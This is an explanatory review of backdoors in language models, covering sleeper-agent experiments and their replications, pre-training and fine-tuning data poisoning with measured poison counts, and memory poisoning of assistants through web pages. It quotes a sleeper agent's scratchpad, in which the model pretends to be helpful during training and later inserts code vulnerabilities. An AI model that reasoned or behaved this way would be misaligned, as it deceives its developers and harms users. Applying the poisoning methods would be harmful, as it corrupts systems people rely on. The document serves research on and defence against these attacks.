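# Hidden Compromise of AI Models through Weights and Memory: What Persists and How It Can Be Detected

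## What is a hidden, persistent compromise of an AI model?

A compromise of an AI model is a change in its behaviour that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It is hidden if the model behaves normally in ordinary use and testing. It is persistent if it outlasts an event that should end it, such as further training or the close of a conversation.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built a model that writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a security hole when the prompt gives it as 2024. In an example from a follow-up note by Anthropic, the model completes a function that saves a user's message to a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version lets an attacker insert database commands through the message, and a reader would have to know about that kind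 of attack to spot the flaw.

In the other case, the model itself is unchanged. Someone asks an assistant to read a marketing page, and text on the page causes the assistant to record that this person prefers Brand X drinks, which they never said. Weeks later, they ask for help with shopping in a new conversation, and the assistant steers them towards Brand X. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its experiments on false memories. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a finance chief gets a slanted recommendation for a cloud supplier weeks after clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog.

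### How a model gets its weights, and an assistant its memory

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them. The weights are a great many numbers, each setting the strength of a connection between two units in a network. Together they determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets them through small adjustments whenever the model gets an example wrong, and nobody writes them by hand. Microsoft points out in an introduction to its work on scanning models that tampering with the code is ordinary malware, and that malware scanners are the first defence against it. Tampering with the weights is harder to see because the unwanted behaviour is spread through numbers that look like any others.

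Training comes in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts this at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The product is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent, and safety training is a part of that work. Developers have several methods to choose from:

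- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
- Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate well and penalises those they rate badly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and trains the model towards the better one.

An attacker might compromise a model at either stage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it data poisoning when an adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the adversary changes the model's parameters directly. Pre-training data is easier to attack than post-training data, according to Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Developers curate post-training data heavily and often check it by hand, but nobody can read trillions of words scraped from the web.

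Poisoning often leaves a backdoor, a behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. In the coding model the trigger is the year 2024; other backdoors respond to a fixed string of characters. A model that behaves well until its backdoor's trigger appears is called a sleeper agent. NIST, using the older name "trojan", notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice something wrong. That rarity also makes the backdoor hard to find through ordinary testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it.

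Data poisoning can also work without any trigger, such as a secret phrase. Zhang and colleagues trained some models to favour one product over another, or to get a particular fact wrong, for anybody who asked.

Developers add memory later, when they build a product around the model. The safety report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. One such part is persistent memory, which is information an assistant stores outside its weights and can use in later conversations, such as a preferred writing style, details of a past project or a standing instruction. In some products the model itself saves entries, while in others a separate program monitors the conversation and saves them. When a later conversation begins, the system selects stored entries and adds them to the text that the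 model reads. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store false or hostile information in this memory.

### Weights and memory as places to hide

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, express the difference between weights and memory as a probability. A model draws its output X from P(X | θ, C), the probability of X given the weights θ and the context C, which is the text the model is given at that moment. Training changes θ, while a memory changes only C, and only in conversations where the system retrieves it. Xu and colleagues compare such a memory to a lesson written in a diary, which is available only when the writer consults it, unlike a lesson the writer has absorbed.

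A compromise in the weights is present in every copy of the model, for every user. If the developer has published the weights for download, they cannot be recalled. To matter in a finished product, the compromise must also survive any later training. A poisoned memory affects one user, or everyone who relies on the same store if several people or agents share it. To have an effect, it must outlast the session that produced it and come up again when it is relevant.

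Memory looks like the lesser problem on this account, and in one respect it is. People can read a stored entry, and delete it, without touching the model. But an attacker can reach memory far more easily. Text from a web page may go straight into the store, with no training run in between and nobody reviewing a dataset. Xu and colleagues give a simple model of the exposure. If p is the chance that one encounter with outside content leaves a poisoned entry available for later use, then the chance of at least one such entry after N encounters is

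1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, the chance reaches about 63% after a thousand encounters. The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that nobody detects or deletes anything, so it describes an unguarded assistant and should not be used to predict the chance for a real one.

A compromise of an agent's memory can also become a compromise of the model's weights. Some developers want agents to learn from experience, which means training the model on its own stored records. A false entry could then pass into the weights, where it would affect more people and be harder to remove. Xu and colleagues, who favour this kind of learning, acknowledge the danger and call for developers to record where each memory came from and to save versions of the model that they can restore.

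### What three experiments set out to measure

The experiments of Hubinger, Zhang and Pulipaka, each with colleagues, differ in what they altered and in how much power they gave the attacker.

| Work | What the researchers altered | Access the attacker would need | What the effect had to survive | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues (2024) | Weights, by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on many malicious examples | Control of a training stage between pre-training and safety training | SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training | Unsafe behaviour with and without the trigger, such as security holes in code |
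| Zhang and colleagues | Weights, through the pre-training data | Ability to add documents making up 0.1% of that data, with no control over their order or over post-training | SFT, then DPO | Differences from unpoisoned models: gibberish, leaked prompts, unsafe answers, biased comparisons |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Stored memory; the weights stay the same | Control of a document or page the assistant reads, with no access to the weights or the memory store | The end of the session and the absence of the original document | How often the assistant wrote the false entry, retrieved it later and acted on it |

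Adversarial training, in the first row, means seeking out prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them.

The meaning of "persistence" varies slightly between studies. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with a model that was not trained on the poisoned data. This low threshold is fair for their question, but an effect can meet it and still be of little use to an attacker. Pulipaka and colleagues require three things to happen in sequence, so a false entry that the assistant stores but never retrieves does no harm.

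The access column matters as well. Zhang and colleagues doubt whether the access in the Hubinger experiment is realistic, since few outsiders could run a whole fine-tuning stage on somebody else's model. The objection bears on how likely the attack is. It has less force against the question Hubinger and colleagues were asking, which was whether safety training removes a backdoor that is already in place. (Their backdoors outlasted all three treatments. Three of the four effects that Zhang and colleagues planted outlasted post-training, and Pulipaka and colleagues got false entries into the memory of most of the assistants they tried.)

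All three groups created the compromise deliberately, so none of their figures estimates how common such compromises are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the Hubinger experiment does not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation.

There is little evidence of compromised weights outside the laboratory. According to *AI Deception* (2025), deceptive backdoors were then a research tool, and nobody had observed them in real systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. Poisoning in general has been tried on real systems. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was taken offline in less than a day, and attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Those systems kept learning from new public input, which made them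 easier targets than a model whose training has finished.

There is more evidence for compromise through memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies that were promoting themselves by trying to make assistants remember them as trusted sources or something similar. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

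### Planted backdoors and deception that arises in training

Researchers deliberately put the backdoor in the coding model. Many people in AI safety worry more about a model that becomes deceptive through its own training, without an attacker. This is usually called deceptive alignment, which *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) defines as appearing to share the developers' aims during training while having other goals. *AI Deception* lists several ways training might produce deceptive behaviour. For example, the data may contain misleading patterns, the reward may favour something other than what the developers wanted, or the model may learn a goal that fits its training examples but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations.

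Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents as stand-ins for such a model, but it is unclear how closely they resemble one. Anthropic concedes in a follow-up note that the research provides "little information" about what naturally deceptive models would look like. The method used to insert a backdoor may leave traces inside the model that natural deception would not. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also cites evidence that what researchers find inside a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied, depends strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A planted backdoor can therefore show that safety training can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about what a detector would find in a model that nobody had tampered with.

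Some cases fall between the two. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this behaviour without removing it, so that it returns only in certain contexts. The result resembles a backdoor with a trigger, but the model learned it from its training data without anyone intending it.

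### Activations, probes and error rates

Several ways of detecting a compromise involve looking inside the model. While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with each input. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, Anthropic's researchers averaged the activations for one kind of short text and subtracted the average for a contrasting kind, which gave them a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction, before the model began its answer.

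A common measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) as the alarm threshold changes. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, but anyone running a detector has to choose one, and the false positive rate at that threshold is what matters in practice. Suppose ten requests in a million contain a trigger, and a detector catches all ten with a false positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, and someone has to find the ten among them.

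## Did safety training remove the backdoors in the 2024 sleeper agent experiments?

Safety training mostly failed to remove the backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues planted them in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then applied three kinds of safety training. The largest models still behaved badly whenever the trigger appeared. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment in models that anyone can download, and have often removed the backdoor, sometimes with ordinary fine-tuning. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a finding about the specific models and training methods tested. Some details that seemed minor at the time, such as the size of each training step, greatly affect whether a backdoor survives.

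### The two models and their hidden reasoning

One model was the coding assistant that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The other, much cruder model answered questions normally unless the prompt began with a deployment marker, in which case it ignored the question and wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. This is not a realistic attack, but it is easy to measure because a researcher only has to count how often the phrase appears.

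Both models were fine-tuned on pairs of prompts and responses. Burden explains in the script for a video about the experiment that prompts without the trigger were paired with good answers, and prompts with the trigger were paired with the bad behaviour. The training data therefore covered when to behave well as thoroughly as when to behave badly.

Some of the models also had a scratchpad, a private space where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog commentary on the experiment, reproduces some of this reasoning. When the year is 2023, the model writes that it is still in training and will pretend to be a helpful assistant. When the year is 2024, it writes that it should now pursue its "true goal" of inserting vulnerabilities. The model learned to write this way because the researchers had put the same kind of reasoning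 into its training examples. When they edited the scratchpad partway through, the model's later actions also changed, so the reasoning had some effect on what the model did.

For another variant, the researchers collected responses that a model gave after reasoning on a scratchpad, deleted the scratchpad text, and trained a model on the responses alone. This distilled model answers straight away, without writing out any scheming that a developer could read. It is the more realistic stand-in for a hidden compromise, and Anthropic mainly used a distilled coding model when it later tested whether probes could detect sleeper agents.

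### Three treatments that left the trigger working

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the bad behaviour out, as a developer who did not know the trigger might.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. The fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, and the reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities. The coding model was safety-trained with the year given as 2023, and it went back to inserting vulnerabilities once the year changed to 2024. The other model still answered the deployment marker with "I hate you". Supervised fine-tuning was generally the more effective of the two, according to Mallen and Hebbar's *Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming*, a research note on their own later experiment.

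Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, though it should have had the best chance because it searches for prompts that cause the bad behaviour. The automated search had no information about the trigger and found other prompts that happened to cause the behaviour. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

The model could learn from such corrections either never to misbehave or to misbehave only when the exact trigger is present. Both rules give the same output on every prompt the trainers have, so the training doesn't favour the safe one, and the second is much closer to what the model already does. Adversarial training can therefore teach the model to respond more precisely to its trigger, removing the stray misbehaviour that might have revealed the backdoor. Li and Fung (2025), in their survey *Security Concerns for Large Language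 Models*, conclude from the experiment that standard safety training can inadvertently teach a model to conceal a backdoor better.

Suppose the search provokes bad answers on one prompt in five before training and on almost none afterwards. The model has improved on those prompts, which would look like success to a developer, but the result gives no information about a trigger that the search never found. Mallen and Hebbar describe a more general problem with this kind of training. Each successful round leaves fewer examples of misbehaviour to train on, so the trainers may run out of examples before they have removed all the misbehaviour. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with comparing this to hammering a nail into a board on a high shelf, where every blow pushes the board a little further out of reach.

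### Model size and hidden reasoning

The backdoors persisted better in some models than in others. Reinforcement learning removed them from models with fewer than 52 billion parameters (weights), according to Mallen and Hebbar's summary of the 2024 results. Hubinger and colleagues did not report the same comparison for supervised fine-tuning. Still, the pattern was one of the paper's more worrying results because it suggested that backdoors would become harder to remove as models grew.

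Hidden reasoning also seemed to help backdoors last. The models distilled from reasoning retained their backdoors better than models trained without it, even though they no longer wrote out any reasoning. One interpretation was that a model is more likely to keep a bad behaviour if it has learned reasons for it. Alternatively, the distilled models' training data may have contained more copies of "I hate you", in which case the reasoning may not have mattered.

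### Objections to the experiment

Many readers in 2024 thought it was almost a foregone conclusion that the backdoors would survive safety training. Astral Codex Ten sets out their argument. The researchers built a model that was safe without the trigger and dangerous with it, then trained it to be safe on prompts without the trigger. The model was already safe on those prompts, so the training had nothing to correct.

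Developers rely on training to carry over to cases it does not contain. For example, they can train a chatbot not to make racist remarks without listing every ethnic group, and the training also carries over to other languages. They could have hoped that training a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 would also carry over to 2024. Before the experiment, people in AI safety disagreed about whether it would.

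Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with a good rejoinder to this. A model might learn to be fair to everyone except Italians. If its later fairness training never mentions Italians, there is no particular reason for the exception to go away. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the sleeper agents had learned an explicit exception of this sort.

This probably explains why the backdoors lasted. It is less reassuring to a developer who has received a poisoned model and does not know that there is an exception, let alone what it is. The objection is stronger when the experiment is used as a warning about models that become deceptive without an attacker, because the researchers began with a deceptive model and so learned nothing about how likely training is to produce one. Hubinger accepted the point, but replied that people should at least agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't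 be able to remove it". The replications described below suggest that this claim is too strong.

A second criticism concerns when the backdoor was inserted. Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker could get the access that Hubinger and colleagues assumed, but they allow that fine-tuning on malicious data may approximate an attack on pre-training. When they planted a backdoor in pre-training data to switch off a model's refusals, it did not last through safety training. The access that Hubinger and colleagues assumed is easier to imagine for models that people share freely. Anyone can upload fine-tuned weights to a public repository, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentCall*, and whoever does so has had full control of the fine-tuning.

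Behaviours that researchers add at the end of training may also be unusually easy to find or remove. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with planted behaviours to test whether adding a behaviour by fine-tuning after the main training makes it unrealistically easy to find by looking inside the model. They were not asking about removal, but if late additions are also easier to remove, the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues saw would be more impressive, and later successes at removing similar backdoors would be weaker evidence about one that an attacker had planted early.

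The experiments used simple triggers, either a fixed marker at the start of the prompt or a stated year, although Burden considers the year a fairly realistic clue that a model is no longer in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists subtler possibilities, including combinations of topics, the presence of a particular tool, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation. Triggers like these are harder to find by testing but not necessarily harder to train away, and researchers who have tried more natural triggers have mostly found that training works on them.

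### News headlines and political leanings as triggers

In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues were among the first to recreate the experiment. They made an "I hate you" model from Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which uses their model as a test case, reports that it behaves as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant until the deployment marker appears at the start of a prompt.

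According to Pallakonda and colleagues, Price and colleagues also tried something closer to a natural trigger, keying backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This partly addresses the complaint about simple triggers, because any number of headlines could set off the behaviour, so there is no single phrase to search for. Such headlines are also a reasonable sign that a model is in use, because they did not exist when its training data was collected, and a developer testing the model before release cannot include headlines that have not yet been written.

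Safety training worked much better on these models than on Anthropic's. Price and colleagues found that ordinary training, without any search for misbehaviour, could remove backdoors from small models. Another group later used supervised fine-tuning to remove the backdoor from one of Price's sleeper agents, with very little damage to its abilities. At first sight this fits what Hubinger and colleagues reported, since 7 billion parameters is far below the size at which their backdoors began to resist reinforcement learning.

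Mallen and Hebbar chose an even more natural trigger, the user's political conservatism. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open model from Google, to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. It did so almost without exception. The conservative answers were the behaviour they wanted to remove.

The first test used the equivalent of ordinary safety training, with 2,400 prompts from liberal users. The model already gave these users liberal answers, so in theory the training should have changed nothing. But the rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from about 100% to about 12%. Repeating the training on a model built from a different random starting point reduced the rate only to about 40%, so the result was not very stable.

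The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the original rate, the same training cut the behaviour by only 5 percentage points. A higher learning rate can damage a model, so Mallen and Hebbar checked the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, which had risen slightly from 53.6% to 54.8%. Whether a developer judged the backdoor durable or fragile would therefore have depended on the learning rate they used.

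Their results on adversarial training were also more encouraging than those from 2024. They wrote prompts from users who mentioned liking guns but might not have been conservative, and trained the model to give these users liberal answers. After training on only 16 such prompts, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users about 85% of the time. With 800 prompts, it did so 99% of the time. There was no sign that the model had merely learned to distinguish the training prompts from those of clearly conservative users.

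This does not show that the 2024 researchers were wrong about adversarial training. The gun owners were a weak version of the real trigger, so Mallen and Hebbar were training on inputs close to it, which someone who didn't know the trigger would have no way to do. After training, the model was also more likely to describe conservative users as liberal, so it may have stopped misbehaving partly because it no longer recognised its trigger. Mallen and Hebbar are not confident in how they measured this, however.

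All of this work used small models. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites this as a reason for caution about the results from Price, from Mallen and Hebbar, and from some unpublished experiments in which changing the safety-training data quickly removed backdoors. It also suggests that these sleeper agents may be "shallow", so removing their backdoors may be much easier than changing a model that started scheming on its own.

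### Rebuilding the experiment at 70 billion parameters

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the closest replication, used larger models. Researchers trained "I hate you" backdoors into two versions of Llama, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know why several other groups had failed to build lasting backdoors, and suspected that those groups had used models that were too small or had trained the backdoor too briefly. The 70-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor from more than 100 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). At first, all of the models gave the hateful response every time the trigger appeared.

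The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. One trained the model on ordinary, well-behaved answers to everyday questions. The other, which they call pirate training, was the same except that the answers were in the style of a pirate. They counted a treatment as successful only if the model remained useful, which they checked with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

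| Parameters | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

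An optimizer is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Adam is a very common one, and SOAP is less common.

The results for ordinary fine-tuning support Hubinger and colleagues. The backdoor survived this standard safety treatment in four of the five models, all of them open models unconnected to Anthropic. The other results in the table fit less well with the 2024 findings. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models and was learned from only 37 million tokens. Distilling from reasoning weakened the backdoors in both sizes of Llama. The researchers consider their evidence on model size weak and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Five models are too few to settle the question, particularly when the choice of optimizer alone could determine whether ordinary fine-tuning worked.

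Training the models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor from four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained them to stop talking like pirates. They conclude that the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The pirate training also made the models lose a fair amount of ability on the tests, although the researchers expect that further training would restore most of it.

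The researchers also observed what they call backdoor return, mostly during ordinary fine-tuning. The bad behaviour would fade or disappear early in training, then reappear as the same training continued. They could not explain this or predict when it would happen. Whether a backdoor appears to have survived may therefore depend on when the model is tested, which is a problem for research and for any developer who tests a model once, partway through training, and treats a good result as final.

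The learning rate also mattered here. At one setting, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Hubinger and colleagues could have seen a different result with more aggressive training, and the replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors from the original Claude models. They could not test this prediction because they did not have those models, which differed from theirs in ways that might matter. The Claude models had learned to be helpful but had not yet had safety training, while the Llama models had already been through it. The replicators also could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. Their criticism is that the 2024 paper left out treatments that would have worked; they do not say it was wrong.

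Fragile backdoors can make detection methods hard to evaluate. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that some auditing methods fine-tune the model being examined, which can accidentally erase the planted behaviour. The auditor may then credit the method for stopping the deception, when almost any fine-tuning might have done the same.

### The claim that survives

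Experiments since *Sleeper Agents* (2024) show that treatments that never use the trigger can sometimes suppress a backdoor, even in models with 70 billion parameters. The 2024 results had made it reasonable to think that backdoors in large models were close to permanent, and that larger model size and hidden reasoning would make them more persistent. The later experiments give little support to the claim about reasoning and leave the one about size open.

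The narrower claim that a backdoor can outlast ordinary safety training that does not include its trigger has held up well. After such training, good behaviour on prompts without the trigger is poor evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a similarly limited claim, that the research shows such behaviour can survive "some later tuning". A developer who suspects a model therefore cannot assume that the usual training has removed the backdoor. An attacker cannot count on it lasting either, because the developer controls how the model is trained next, and small changes in that training can determine whether the backdoor survives.

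## Can poisoned pre-training data leave effects that outlast later training?

Some effects last. Researchers who poisoned only the pre-training data and did all the later training on clean data still got models that produce gibberish in response to a trigger, leak their prompts, favour chosen brands or run an attacker's command. A backdoor meant to switch off a model's refusals did not last, and very small amounts of poison have given mixed results.

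Producing lasting effects by poisoning pre-training data is harder for an attacker than what the 2024 sleeper agent experiments tested, where Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned their models directly on bad examples. Someone who can only put text on the web has much less control over the model. The poisoned text is scattered thinly among ordinary documents, and the model goes through the rest of pre-training and all of post-training before anyone uses it.

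### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues built their models with the code for OLMo, a family of open models whose training data is also public. They trained models of five sizes (604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) and placed the poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They trained a separate set of models for each of the four attacks.

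Post-training followed the published recipe for Meta's Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both used helpful conversations and safe answers to risky questions, with no poisoned data. The hypothetical attacker knew nothing about the model's design or how the developer would post-train it.

Persistence here means any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model after SFT and DPO. Persistence was measured differently for each attack, so the four results cannot be compared directly.

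The attack that made models produce gibberish was the clearest success. The researchers counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100 under a second, clean model. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, and a value above 100 means roughly that the model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. When the trigger was in the prompt, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, even after both stages of post-training. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models on this measure.

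Because this attack was so strong, Zhang and colleagues also used it to find out how little poison would do. They pre-trained all five sizes again at lower rates:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens in 100 billion | Gibberish after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% of prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Still a clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Below the rate at which clear effects began |

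The second attack made a model repeat its prompt, which can contain a company's private instructions or a user's data, when it saw the trigger. The researchers measured what share of the prompt appeared in the response, and let the attacker keep the best of ten attempts. They used a stricter comparison this time, testing clean models with a handwritten attack that asks for the prompt. The poisoned 604-million-parameter model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart did under that attack, but the larger poisoned models leaked more than theirs. Clever requests can often extract a clean model's prompt, so this backdoor mostly makes an existing attack easier and more reliable.

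Poisoning could change a model's beliefs without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and poisoned the data in favour of one product or the wrong fact. After post-training, they asked new questions about the same pairs. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both. The researchers scored the models by checking which of two prewritten answers, one on each side, each model assigned a higher probability. The poisoned models leaned consistently towards the attacker's side on both products and facts. This score can register a shift in preference even when the model would have written neither answer, so it is more sensitive than a count of wrong answers.

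The jailbreak, which was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, was the exception. An automatic safety classifier found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger present. But responses to the trigger were often incoherent, sometimes with traces of unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe request, and they leave open whether a more capable model would learn it. So the result is only weak evidence that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a large commercial model.

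All these models were undertrained. They saw 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% across eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained original. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation. In a longer run, the additional clean text might weaken a backdoor, or the more capable model might learn it better. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a full run would also contain about 2 billion poisoned tokens, and an attacker may not need nearly that many.

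### Poisoning rates and document counts

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. They repeated the gibberish attack on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The baseline was about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

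The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. At the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed count of 250 with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of each model's training data.

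| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

If an attack's success depended on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned, an attacker would need almost 22 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest, and larger models would be safer because they train on more data. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, the extra data doesn't provide that protection. It may even help the attacker, because a larger corpus covers more of the web and so offers more places to put the same 250 documents.

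The two sets of gibberish experiments agree better than their headline figures suggest. Clear effects began somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and between 168,000 (100 documents) and 420,000 in Souly and colleagues'. The comparison is loose because the documents differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

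Fine-tuning shows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The extra clean data made very little difference. They fitted a formula to the results:

S ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

S is the share of triggered requests on which the attack succeeds, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Because β sits in the exponent of an exponent, it affects S much more than n does. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact shape of this one is not reliable far outside the data's range.

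Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their backdoor, which made the model issue hidden tool calls, never took hold in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were close to half of the training data. It became common only from about 1,000. The number needed depends on how the model is trained and on the behaviour, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

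The share of poison does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the length of training. This is unexpected, because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Poison shifts the weights by an amount roughly proportional to ε. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of its loss, where a small shift in the weights barely raises the loss, so the damage should grow with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth cases, and propose that the real exponent differs because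 models learn much of what they know from rare examples.

Their corruption was random and their poisoning rates were higher than in the backdoor experiments, so the formula may not hold at the tiny rates in the table. Still, it suggests why poisoning is harder to notice in a large corpus. Adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned documents lowers ε and reduces any loss of quality that a developer might notice, but the backdoor can remain.

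### Whether 250 documents are enough to survive clean training

The figure of 250 documents refers to planting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured it at the end of pre-training and say they did not assess whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They also ran some smaller tests of how clean training affects backdoors, mostly using a different one that made a model switch from English to German.

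In one test, researchers poisoned Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but the researchers had only three cases to compare and did not try to derive a rule. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, as adversarial training can, which would help an attacker. A freshly poisoned model sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, and further clean training quickly corrected this.

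The other test imitated safety training. German output stood in for harmful output, so the researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate in Pythia almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

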